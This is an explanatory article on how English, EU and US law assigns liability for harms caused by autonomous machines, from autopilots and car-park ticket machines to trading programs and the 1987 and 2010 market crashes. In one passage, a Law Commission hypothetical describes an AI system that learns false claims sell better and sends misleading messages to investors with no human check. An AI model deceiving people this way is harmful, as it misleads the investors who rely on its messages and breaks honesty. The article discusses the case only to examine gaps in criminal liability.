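# Machines built to act without human intervention, and how the law assigns responsibility for them

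## Automated and autonomous machines, and the legal tests they meet

An autonomous system is a machine that makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one. Autopilots have flown aircraft this way, within narrow limits, for most of a century, and share-trading programs make such decisions many times a second. Other examples are self-driving cars and AI agents, which are AI systems that choose their own steps towards a goal set by a person. When one of these machines causes harm, a court or regulator has to find a person or company to hold responsible, and most of the available rules were developed for people who acted for themselves.

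An automated system carries out fixed steps while a person remains in charge of the activity. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman uses cars to explain how this differs from autonomy. Cruise control regulates a car's speed, but the driver supervises it and continues to drive. An autonomous car makes decisions without input from a driver, and may not have one. Many systems fall between the two, and the car industry divides this range into six levels.

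Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call an AI system fully autonomous when it can make and carry out decisions without human approval. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with intelligence, since a program with one simple rule can meet the definition and a program that only gives advice does not, however sophisticated it is.

### One trading program in three versions

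A hypothetical fund invests other people's money in shares. Its program buys a share when the price drops well below its recent average and sells when the price recovers. The examples that follow use the same code and change only the person's place in the process.

In the proposing version, the program fills in each order, say ten thousand shares of one company at £5, and a trader sees the details before approving or rejecting it. How useful her review is depends on her workload. If the program makes three hundred proposals in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in her position will at some point stop using their own judgment and approve whatever the machine suggests.

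In the watched version, the program sends its orders straight to the market while the trader follows them on a screen, with a stop button in reach. She now learns of each order after it has gone. If the program sends fifty orders a second and she needs ten seconds to notice a fault and press the button, five hundred orders will already be in the market. She may need longer than that. Chesterman, writing about backup drivers, doubts that people who are not actively engaged in a task can stay attentive long enough to be useful in an emergency. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes how an operator begins to assume that a system is infallible as it improves, and monitors it less. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or fail to notice its errors.

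In the unwatched version, nobody sits at the screen, and much real trading works this way. The definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* in the FCA Handbook, the rulebook of Britain's financial regulator, covers systems that work "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". People still make many decisions beforehand. They choose the shares and how much money to risk, test the program, and install pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that stop an order from reaching the market if it breaks a set limit. They know what sort of trades the program will make, but they don't learn about any particular trade until they read the records.

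European regulators mostly treat the proposing version much like the other two, although a human approves everything. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Union's securities regulator, leaves a program outside the rules on algorithmic trading if it only informs a trader of an opportunity and plays no part in execution. The rules apply once the program settles the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a trader must authorise each order before it goes out. The fund's proposing program fills in the price and the quantity, so it falls under the rules.

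### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the program misreads a price and orders a million shares instead of ten thousand. The trader approves the order in the proposing version, but in the other two it goes out without approval. The buying drives up the price, which then falls back, and the investors lose a fifth of their money. They sue the company that manages the fund for negligence, meaning harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The tests below are from English law. Other common-law countries use much the same tests, though details vary.

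The investors need to show that the manager owed them a duty of care. The leading case is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", those whom their actions closely affect, and that a manufacturer could owe this duty to a consumer it had never dealt with. A company that trades other people's money clearly owes them a duty of care, whether or not somebody was watching the program. Other traders who lost money in the same price swing would find it much harder to show that the company owed them a duty, because English courts seldom recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss.

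The court must next decide whether there was a breach, meaning that the manager did less than a reasonable manager would have done. If the program only proposed the order, the court would ask why a competent trader approved one a hundred times the normal size. If the trader was watching the program, the court would ask how fast she reacted and whether the company had given her a job that a human being can do. If nobody was at the screen, it would examine the testing, the limits and the decision to leave the program alone. A missing pre-trade control would be strong evidence of carelessness, and the absence of a trader might be too. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers under a senior judge, takes this approach in its non-binding statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer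 liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thinks much will depend on the supervision that someone exercised over the machine, or should have exercised.

The investors must also prove factual causation, meaning that the loss would not have happened "but for" the breach. More than one person's conduct can pass this test. There would have been no bad order if the programmer had written the price check correctly, and the order would not have reached the market if the trader had rejected it. A defendant can reply that an unconnected event broke the chain of causation. The absence of a witness is not much of an obstacle when a program follows fixed rules, since engineers can reproduce the mistake by feeding it the same prices. Causation is harder to prove with a black box, a system whose reasons for a given output even its makers cannot recover. The Taskforce considered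 such problems no more severe than those courts meet elsewhere. It also pointed to an existing way round them, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out. Where several parties each broke a duty and together caused one harm, but no single breach was necessary or sufficient for it, a claimant may only have to show that a given party materially contributed. Even so, the Law Gazette reported that the panel expected that "liability gaps" might emerge over proof of causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

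Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, even if they could not have foreseen how it came about. The outcome then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2020) illustrates this with two classic cases that are hard to reconcile. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open with warning lamps beside it. A lamp fell in while children were playing there, and the explosion burned a boy. The claim succeeded because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even though nobody could have predicted an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, and an eruption from below the surface burned a worker. The employer should have guarded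 against a splash, but the claim failed because nobody could have foreseen the eruption.

A court will find the investors' loss foreseeable in all three versions if it describes the harm as "loss from a trading program placing orders it should not", but it may not if it describes the harm more narrowly, as "loss from this program misreading this kind of price". The trader's presence makes little difference, except that she might have noticed odd behaviour in the preceding weeks and warned the company.

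Foreseeable harm alone does not make a defendant liable in negligence, however. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed rigorous tests and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant while cleaning. The harm is foreseeable, even if very unlikely, because a machine that moves around the same rooms as an infant might obviously hurt one. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they did not breach their duty and owe nothing in negligence. The Commission notes the awkward possibility that, on this reasoning, *every* harm from an unpredictable machine counts as foreseeable. If so, liability depends almost entirely on whether the defendant breached their duty.

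The absence of a human operator matters most where the law requires a guilty mind, as it does for most crimes and some civil claims, though not for negligence. The fund's program might, for example, place large orders and cancel them at once to give other traders a false idea of demand. A trader who approves each order, knowing its purpose, has the required state of mind, and one who watches the pattern on a screen and lets it run may have it too. If nobody is watching, a prosecutor has to show what the person who wrote or released the program knew when doing so.

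When an AI system commits the harmful act, there may be no person with the state of mind that the crime requires. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false claims sell better and sends them with no human check. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. Because no employee read the messages, it would be difficult to show that anyone knew they were false. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and taking it unreasonably, and a company that had tested its system carefully could argue that it did neither. Prosecuting the company instead of its staff does not help, because a company generally has a state of mind only through attribution. This is the legal step of treating a person's knowledge or intent as the company's own, and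 here no person has the required knowledge or intent. Chesterman takes a similar view of driverless cars, arguing that the civil rules need only modest amendment but that the criminal rules, which direct blame at a human driver, fit badly.

### Liability for another's fault, or for nobody's

Courts cannot currently hold a machine responsible because it is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, owe a duty or appear as a defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares a machine to a dog, which can injure people but is legally an object. The Law Commission discusses giving some AI systems legal personality, but warns that developers could use them as "liability shields" and that a machine would need its own assets to be worth suing. For now, only a person or company can be held liable. Three rules allow a claimant to hold one liable without proving that the defendant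 itself was careless.

Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for a wrong committed by another, most often an employer for an employee. With the proposing program, if the trader carelessly approves the million-share order in the course of her job, her employer is liable. The Taskforce rejects treating the unwatched program as a kind of employee to reach the same result. As Mishcon de Reya explain, it reasoned that a party can be vicariously liable only for someone who is also liable, and a program never is. The investors must therefore base their claim on an earlier human mistake, such as an engineer's failure to test the program, or on the company's own poor arrangements. The Taskforce identified one exception, for "non-delegable" duties such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI system causes the harm, even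 if the decision to use the system was reasonable.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. According to Huberman, it applies to unusually dangerous activities and covers only the kind of harm that makes them so, which means causation still matters. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the case for strict liability is strongest where nobody can reconstruct how human and machine interacted, since victims would otherwise go without compensation. The drawback is that a defendant who did everything right pays as much as one who did not. English private law has no general rule of strict liability for trading losses, so the fund's investors cannot rely on it.

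Product liability is the most common form of strict liability. Under the regime that Britain and other European countries adopted from the 1980s, the producer of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, and an importer or supplier may have to do so instead. The Law Commission says the aim is to place responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Liability largely does not depend on whether anybody was supervising the product, although a victim who ignored warnings may receive less. These rules matter a great deal for cars and robots but hardly at all for the fund, because they protect people and their property, not investment returns. *Operational Agency* (2026), by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Hanwen Chang, reports that American courts often decline to treat software as a "product", so claimants have to sue in negligence instead.

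### Accountability, foreseeability and control

These rules rest on three questions about any machine that causes harm. The first is accountability, or who must explain the outcome and bear its legal consequences. The second is foreseeability, or what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. The third is control, or who has the practical power to set the machine's limits, change its behaviour or stop it. When a driver runs a red light, all three usually point to the driver, but with autonomous machines they often point to different people.

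Suppose the fund bought its program from a software company whose engineers know from testing that the program sometimes misreads prices, but have told nobody. A trader at the fund can stop the program. A test of foreseeability would point to the engineers, and a test of control over the next order would point to the trader, but the fund itself is accountable to the regulator. ESMA holds an investment firm "fully and solely responsible" for following the trading rules when it uses somebody else's algorithm.

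Reed and colleagues find this split throughout the AI industry. The developer builds a model and knows its weaknesses, but doesn't know how people will use it. Often a deployer, which may have less technical skill than the developer, then adapts the model into a service. The user knows what the service is being used for, but may be unaware of the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues object that placing the whole regulatory burden on any one of these parties makes it liable for things it could neither know nor control.

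Commentators disagree about how serious this is. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) treats tort law in this area as resting on the user's control and the maker's foresight, and argues that AI agents weaken both at once. This would leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly held responsible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) replies, in effect, that courts have dealt with such questions for centuries. The Taskforce is closer to the second view. It considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That exception would be wider if judges described the acts narrowly, as in *Doughty*, rather than broadly, as in *Hughes*.

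Contracts can give a firm, in advance, some of the information and control it would otherwise lack over a machine built by someone else. ESMA expects a firm that buys a trading algorithm to secure access to the supplier's test records and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

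## Autopilots, ticket machines and computers as their owners' tools, 1940s to 1990s

ESMA follows an old principle when it holds an investment firm responsible for an algorithm that somebody else wrote. The principle is that a machine is a tool, and whoever sets it going is responsible for what it does. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, judges applied it to an aircraft's autopilot, a car park's ticket machine and an insurer's computer. At the end of the 1990s, American legislators wrote a version of it into statute for contracts formed between computers.

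The principle has less effect in negligence than in contract. In a negligence claim, it stops the operator from blaming the machine, but the claimant still has to show that the operator was careless. In contract law, the machine's output counts as its owner's own act, whether or not anyone was careless.

### The pilot who looked out every 15 seconds

On the morning of 18 July 1947, a US Army fighter was crossing Ohio on autopilot at 220 miles an hour when it hit a small private plane flying at the same height. The collision killed the small plane's owner, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18. The resulting claims against the United States were made under a statute that makes the federal government liable for its employees' negligence. A federal district judge in northern Ohio heard them in *Brouse v. United States* (1949).

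The Army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals and never saw the other plane. He did not know he had hit it until he returned to base. At his speed, his plane covered nine-tenths of a mile in 15 seconds. The judge found that those in charge of the Army plane had not kept a proper lookout, that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision, and that the flight had broken civil aviation rules. He did not say how often the pilot should have looked. He held that people in charge of a plane "under robot control" had an "unavoidable" duty to keep watch, and that the duty was especially clear on an established airway. He awarded just under $20,000 in all.

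If anything, the autopilot made the case simpler. It held a course but could not detect other aircraft, so anyone who switched it on knew that a person had to watch for them. A collision on a busy route was an obvious danger, and the pilot was there to prevent it. Legal responsibility then passed to his employer, which paid.

The opinion is short, and one legal database lists only three later cases that cite it, but the idea behind it lasted. Ryan Calo, a law professor who has traced the history of robots in American courts, told Popular Science (*The Secret History Of American Robot Law*) that courts in the 1990s were still invoking the human's duty to monitor an autopilot.

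### More work for the machine, the same blame for the pilot

By the time of the Ohio collision, autopilots could do much more than hold a course. That same year, a US military aircraft flew from Newfoundland to England, including the landing, on a program its crew had set before take-off. Most of the crew played cards and read books. Elish and Hwang (2015) describe this flight as part of a longer history in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*. They examined lawsuits, regulations and accident investigations in American aviation, and found that responsibility stayed with pilots and airlines while machines took over more and more of the flying.

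Aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it. This is fair only if the pilot can overrule the autopilot, and a separate rule requires manufacturers to let the pilot disconnect it quickly or overpower it by hand. Under guidance from 2011, if the autopilot fails while the plane is climbing, cruising or descending, the design must leave the pilot three seconds to correct the fault and still fly safely. During manoeuvres and on the approach to landing, one second is enough. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

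The court cases are more mixed. Pilots could be at fault for relying on the autopilot without watching it, as in *Brouse*, or for not using it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The claimant blamed air traffic control, but the court blamed the pilot, partly because he had not switched on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence.

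Manufacturers usually escaped liability. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the claimants argued that a plane had flown into a mountain because its crew had knocked an unguarded autopilot switch without noticing. The claim against the autopilot's maker failed because its manual had warned of accidental operation. Other claimants won against the aircraft manufacturer Piper with evidence of a kind that seldom survives a crash, which showed that the autopilot had been engaged and had malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disconnect it.

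An airline could also lose without any proof that its staff had made a mistake. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a faulty autopilot threw the plane into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger, a day after mechanics had replaced one of the autopilot's parts. A jury cleared the airline, but the appeal court reversed the verdict because the airline had to prove that it could neither have known about the cause nor prevented it. Elish and Hwang class this as strict liability, but as they describe it, the court only moved the burden of proof, so an airline that could explain the fault might still have won.

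Accident investigators also tended to attribute crashes to the pilot. When both engines of a plane failed soon after take-off in 1934 and it crashed, they gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank. Their report also recorded that the fuel gauge did not work properly and that nobody had measured how much fuel the plane used before putting it into service. The federal safety board still attributed most of American carriers' accidents between 1978 and 1990 to crew error, a period when automation was increasing and flying was getting safer.

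Elish and Hwang call the human operator a "liability sponge" because the operator takes on responsibility for actions spread across a whole system. Elish later developed this idea as the "moral crumple zone". They suggest that pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot. Their evidence shows who was blamed better than it shows who paid. It comes from a fairly small number of cases and from conversations with two aviation lawyers, and in many of the cases an airline or the government paid. A pilot whose employer pays still loses a reputation and perhaps a career, but the victims have a defendant who can compensate them, which is much of the purpose of liability.

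### A car park with nobody at the entrance

A contract requires two parties to agree, so a sale made through a machine raises the question of when the machine's owner agreed.

In 1964 Francis Thornton, a freelance trumpeter, drove to a new automatic car park in London. A notice outside listed the charges and said that cars were parked at their owners' risk. There was no attendant. At the entrance, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Thornton checked the time on it and put it in his pocket. Three hours later he paid at the office and went to load his car, where he was severely injured in an accident. The trial judge held him and the car park company equally to blame and awarded him £3,637.

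The company accepted its half of the blame but argued that Thornton had agreed not to hold it liable. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed on the premises, and one of these excluded liability for injuries to customers. The conditions were on a pillar opposite the ticket machine, so a driver would have had to park and walk back to read them. The argument could succeed only if the exclusion was part of the contract, and neither side can add terms to a contract after making it.

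Older cases about railway tickets favoured the company. A clerk who held out a ticket was offering the terms printed on it, and a passenger who kept the ticket accepted them, because he could have handed it back and asked for his money. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), Lord Denning, the senior judge in England's Court of Appeal, called this a fiction, since hardly anyone read the conditions. He also thought it could not apply to a machine, because a customer can't hand the ticket back to it. He reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready for use, and the customer accepts by setting it off, usually by putting money in a slot. Thornton was to pay when he left the car park, so Denning treated him as accepting when his car moved forward and changed the light at the entrance. The ticket came after that, so its conditions could not alter the contract.

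The other two judges reached the same result without deciding exactly when the contract began. All three agreed that the company had not done enough to draw attention to such a severe condition, which was sufficient to decide the case. Denning's account of offer and acceptance is therefore his own, although it explains well how a machine can make a contract. Nobody at the company knew that Thornton had arrived, but the company had agreed in advance by installing the machine and putting up a notice with prices. Having no clerk also put the company at a disadvantage, because customers had no chance to refuse the terms once the machine was running.

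### The insurer and its "unimaginative" computer

The car park's machine did what its owner wanted, but in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court considered a computer that had given away something its owner wanted to keep.

Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12.45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium, then went to see State Farm's local agent and told him about the accident. The agent collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office, but did not mention the accident or note when he had received the payment. On Monday the agent told the company's claims adjuster about the accident. The adjuster told the claims superintendent, who warned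 the division that handled policies.

Meanwhile State Farm had processed the cheque as usual. The computer had no information about the accident or the time of payment, and it reinstated the policy from 12.01 a.m. on 4 October, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice of reinstatement to Bockhorst on 10 October and did not tell him until 18 November that he had no cover.

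State Farm was entitled to refuse cover for a loss that had already happened. Under Kansas law it could give up that right only intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts, and it argued that neither condition was met. It said that its policy division learned of the accident only after the payment was in the computer and could not be removed, and that the notice was the unavoidable result of the computer's "inexorable processes".

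The court rejected both parts of this argument. Several employees had known about the accident since 6 October, and a company is responsible for what one department knows when another department acts. The notice was also avoidable. State Farm conceded that nobody would have entered the payment if the agent had reported the accident, and that the computer would have used the correct time if he had supplied it. The judges wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault"; they thought that a computer does only what people tell it to do.

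That sentence is broader than the decision. State Farm lost because its own staff knew the facts, let the notice go out and then waited more than five weeks to object. If nobody at the company had heard about the accident, the notice would still have been State Farm's act, but the company would have lacked the knowledge needed to give up a right. Treating a computer as a tool establishes whose act it was, but not what anyone knew at the time. That question returned in Singapore in *Quoine v B2C2*, where programs had traded with each other.

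### Contracts that no person has read

By the 1990s some companies bought and sold goods by computer with nobody reading the orders. A carmaker's system would send an order when its stock of a part fell to a set level. The supplier's system would check that the order was within its limits, confirm it and arrange delivery. If the price of the part then collapsed, the carmaker might try to get out of the deal by arguing that no human had agreed to it.

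The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that takes effect only in states that adopt it, ruled out that argument. California was the first to adopt it, in September 1999, according to the law firm Thelen Reid's *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law*. Every other state except New York has since followed, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

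The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or answer a transaction without further attention from the person using it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Maine's version of the section, the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, uses the same wording. A program and a person can also form a contract, for example when a customer clicks a button knowing that the website will then complete the sale. According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, which is close to Denning's reasoning about the car park.

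Section 14 settles whether there is a contract. Whose contract it is depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". That test is nearly circular on its own, but the drafters resolve this in their comments by calling the program a tool, so that a person's acts include what their electronic agent does. An order that a carmaker's computer sends is therefore the carmaker's order, just as if an employee had typed it.

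The federal equivalent, which does less, became law on 30 June 2000 as part of the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). E-SIGN bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. It leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable.

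The model Act also has a rule about mistakes, which favours a person dealing with a machine and puts most of the loss from a bad design on the party that chose it. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website, and the site gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can cancel if she tells the seller promptly once she notices, follows reasonable instructions about returning the goods and has not benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can prevent the problem by adding a confirmation screen. The seller has no such right if its own program makes the mistake. Unless the two sides had agreed on a security check that would have caught the error, the seller must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is much less generous.

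### When the operator cannot watch or predict the machine

The machines in these cases were all predictable. A pilot in 1947 knew that his autopilot would keep flying straight, whatever was in front of it. State Farm's computer ran a deterministic program, which follows rules its programmer wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. When such a machine produces a bad result, it is usually because somebody gave it a wrong instruction, left out a fact or failed to keep watch.

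In *Frye v. Baskin*, a case from around 1950 that Popular Science describes, a teenager gave his date step-by-step instructions while she drove. The jury treated him as the driver. Calo considers it the first case in which a court saw one person as another's robot and excused her for that reason.

The principle is harder to apply when nobody can watch the machine effectively. The duty in *Brouse* assumes that a pilot who looks out will see trouble in time to act. Elish and Hwang point to research in which pilots' awareness generally declined as automation increased, and to the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the instruments that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not understand what was happening. All 228 people on board died. American news reports led with the pilots' errors, although the icing problem was known but not yet fixed.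 A duty to watch that requires more than people can do will leave someone to blame after each accident but prevent few accidents. The machine would still be a tool under Elish and Hwang's approach, but responsibility would extend beyond its operator to the engineers who design the software and the controls.

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that claimants can still prove fault without finding the faulty line of code. Under the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from the accident. The *Nelson* court did something similar when it left the airline to explain why its autopilot had failed. Modern machines also record what they do in detail, so claimants may have far better evidence than the families of people who died in early air crashes. Casey's argument seems right for most accidents, but the inference works only if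 carelessness is the likely explanation, and it is much weaker for a machine like the Law Commission's household robot.

Unpredictable behaviour causes less trouble in contract than in negligence. A supplier who receives an order can't see inside the buyer's program, so it would be unfair to let the buyer escape the contract because the program did something nobody expected. The buyer chose to use the program and can limit what it spends. In negligence, a defendant can argue that nobody could have predicted the behaviour, because the harm must have been foreseeable. Calo told Popular Science that courts had not yet had to deal with robots capable of "emergent behavior", or conduct that nobody programmed. In *Robots in American Law* (2016), he concludes that judges on the whole have poor and increasingly outdated ideas about robots and are badly placed to handle what comes next.

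A comment to the 1999 Act describes an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, which can act only within its programming. The comment also raises the possibility that, within the Act's useful life, programs would learn from experience, rewrite their own instructions and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". The Act has no separate rule for such programs, and the comment leaves it to the courts to extend the definition of an electronic agent to cover them.

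## Why trading was handed to machines, and what their failures changed, 1980s to 2013

In share trading, an order that arrives a second late may be worthless. A carmaker whose computer orders parts, by contrast, could have a person approve each order and lose very little, since a part that arrives an hour late is still useful. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) recounts that people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades in financial markets as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s. Nearly all of that trading is now electronic.

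Traders used machines to split up large orders as well as for speed. A fund that wants to sell billions of dollars' worth of shares can't offer them all at once without driving down the price, so its broker splits the sale into many small orders. Gensler (2010), then chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, described to a Senate committee how a program does this. The customer picks settings from a menu, such as how long the sale should last and the largest share of the market's trading it may make up, and clicks "OK". The program then sends the orders without human intervention.

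Programs can also trade for long hours at little cost. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, trades for about 23 hours a day, five days a week. Keeping one person at a screen throughout takes three full-time traders. Programs are consistent too. A program set to sell if the price drops by 5 per cent will do so, whereas a trader who has resolved to do the same may lose her nerve.

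Trading became cheaper as it became electronic, but Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Competition to trade millionths of a second faster came later, and the case for it is weaker.

### Races won by a few millionths of a second

Suppose a dealer in New York offers units in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 at $100 each. The price of the E-mini then jumps in Chicago, and each unit is now worth $100.05. Until the dealer cancels the old offer, anyone can buy at $100 and gain five cents a unit. The dealer and its rivals all have the same information, so they send their messages to cancel or buy at about the same moment. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first succeeds. Economists call the rivals' trade "latency arbitrage."

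Speed races between trading firms are hard to measure because ordinary market records leave out failed messages, and so leave out the losers. Aquilina and colleagues obtained London Stock Exchange records that included these messages for nine weeks in autumn 2015. They found that the average company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races made a loss when the shares were valued a second later, but the researchers estimated the total at about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

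A trader who approved each order would need at least a second to read it, 100,000 times as long as a ten-microsecond winning margin. By the time she approved a price, it would no longer be available. If she covered all hundred companies, she would face more than a hundred races a minute. Her wages would be a smaller obstacle, since ten seconds of even a well-paid trader's time costs less than £2.

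The delay does far less damage to a fund that plans to hold its shares for months, so it can still ask a trader to approve orders. But if a dealer who keeps standing offers in the market needs a person's approval to cancel one, faster firms will take the offer every time its price goes out of date, and the dealer must either charge all customers more or stop making offers. Six firms won 82 per cent of the London races, and much of what they won came from slower participants.

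Some of this pressure comes from how exchanges execute orders. An exchange could collect orders over short intervals and execute them together at a single price, so arriving a microsecond earlier would bring no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such a design would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent by ending the races. If the intervals lasted a fraction of a second, people would still be too slow to approve each order, but firms would have less reason to resent an automatic safety check that takes a few microseconds.

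### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Computers already had a part in the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6 per cent. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8 per cent. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) describes two strategies that people have often blamed. Both were forms of program trading, in which computers traded many shares at once when certain conditions were met.

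The first was portfolio insurance, which was supposed to limit a fund's losses. A computer model calculated what proportion of the fund should be in shares, and this proportion fell as prices fell. The insurers usually sold futures on a share index, which was cheaper than selling the shares themselves. The second strategy, index arbitrage, exploited any gap between the price of the futures and the price of the shares. When futures became cheap relative to the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, using a system that sent large batches of orders electronically to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. The two strategies could form a loop. Insurers' sales pushed down futures, arbitrageurs' sales then pushed down shares, and lower share prices led the insurers to sell more futures, as their models required.

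The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, found that bad trade figures and a proposed tax law started the decline. The early falls then set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, and other traders sold because they expected more of it. On the Monday, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Their strategy depended on finding buyers whenever the model required a sale, and there were too few when so many traders were selling at once.

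People were still involved in the process, however. According to Carlson, insurers ran their models only from time to time and traded in batches. A former member of the task force's staff recalls, in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, that brokers still phoned their futures orders through to Chicago. Portfolio insurance was therefore closer to a program that proposes trades than to one that trades unsupervised. The people who placed the orders could have stopped, but they had promised clients they would follow the formula. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported concerns that portfolio insurance could "snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

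The account of the loop became known as the cascade theory, and the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The CFTC (1988) doubted it, arguing that the theory rested on assumptions that might not match how people traded, and that the gap between futures and shares resulted from the general fall in prices rather than causing it. The CFTC had a stake in the question, since it supervised the futures markets and the task force wanted one agency, preferably the Federal Reserve, to coordinate rules across markets. But Carlson also lists causes that had little to do with trading programs. Trades on the New York exchange appeared more than an hour late, and investors had to find large sums at short notice to cover losses on futures. The programs probably deepened a fall that would have happened anyway.

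The task force recommended "circuit breakers", which are limits on price movements and pauses in trading that apply to everyone. Exchanges adopted them. According to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, the New York Stock Exchange now halts trading temporarily when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent.

### A sell program with no price limit

None of those halts would have stopped the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in its early stages, because most of the fall took less than five minutes and the market recovered almost at once. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

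Prices had been falling all day because of bad news from Europe, and fewer people than usual were willing to buy. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the market's volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, the program would try to sell 7,200 in the next minute instead of 900, however low the price had fallen.

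The seller had used volume as a measure of how many contracts the market could absorb. This works on a calm day, when heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. On 6 May, high-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts, but they hold few contracts for long and soon began to sell as well. Their programs then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds shortly before the low point, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The trading added to volume without adding lasting buyers, and the sell program responded to the higher volume by sending orders faster. Meanwhile, arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

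By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. In half a second the price fell by more than 1 per cent. Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, then halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

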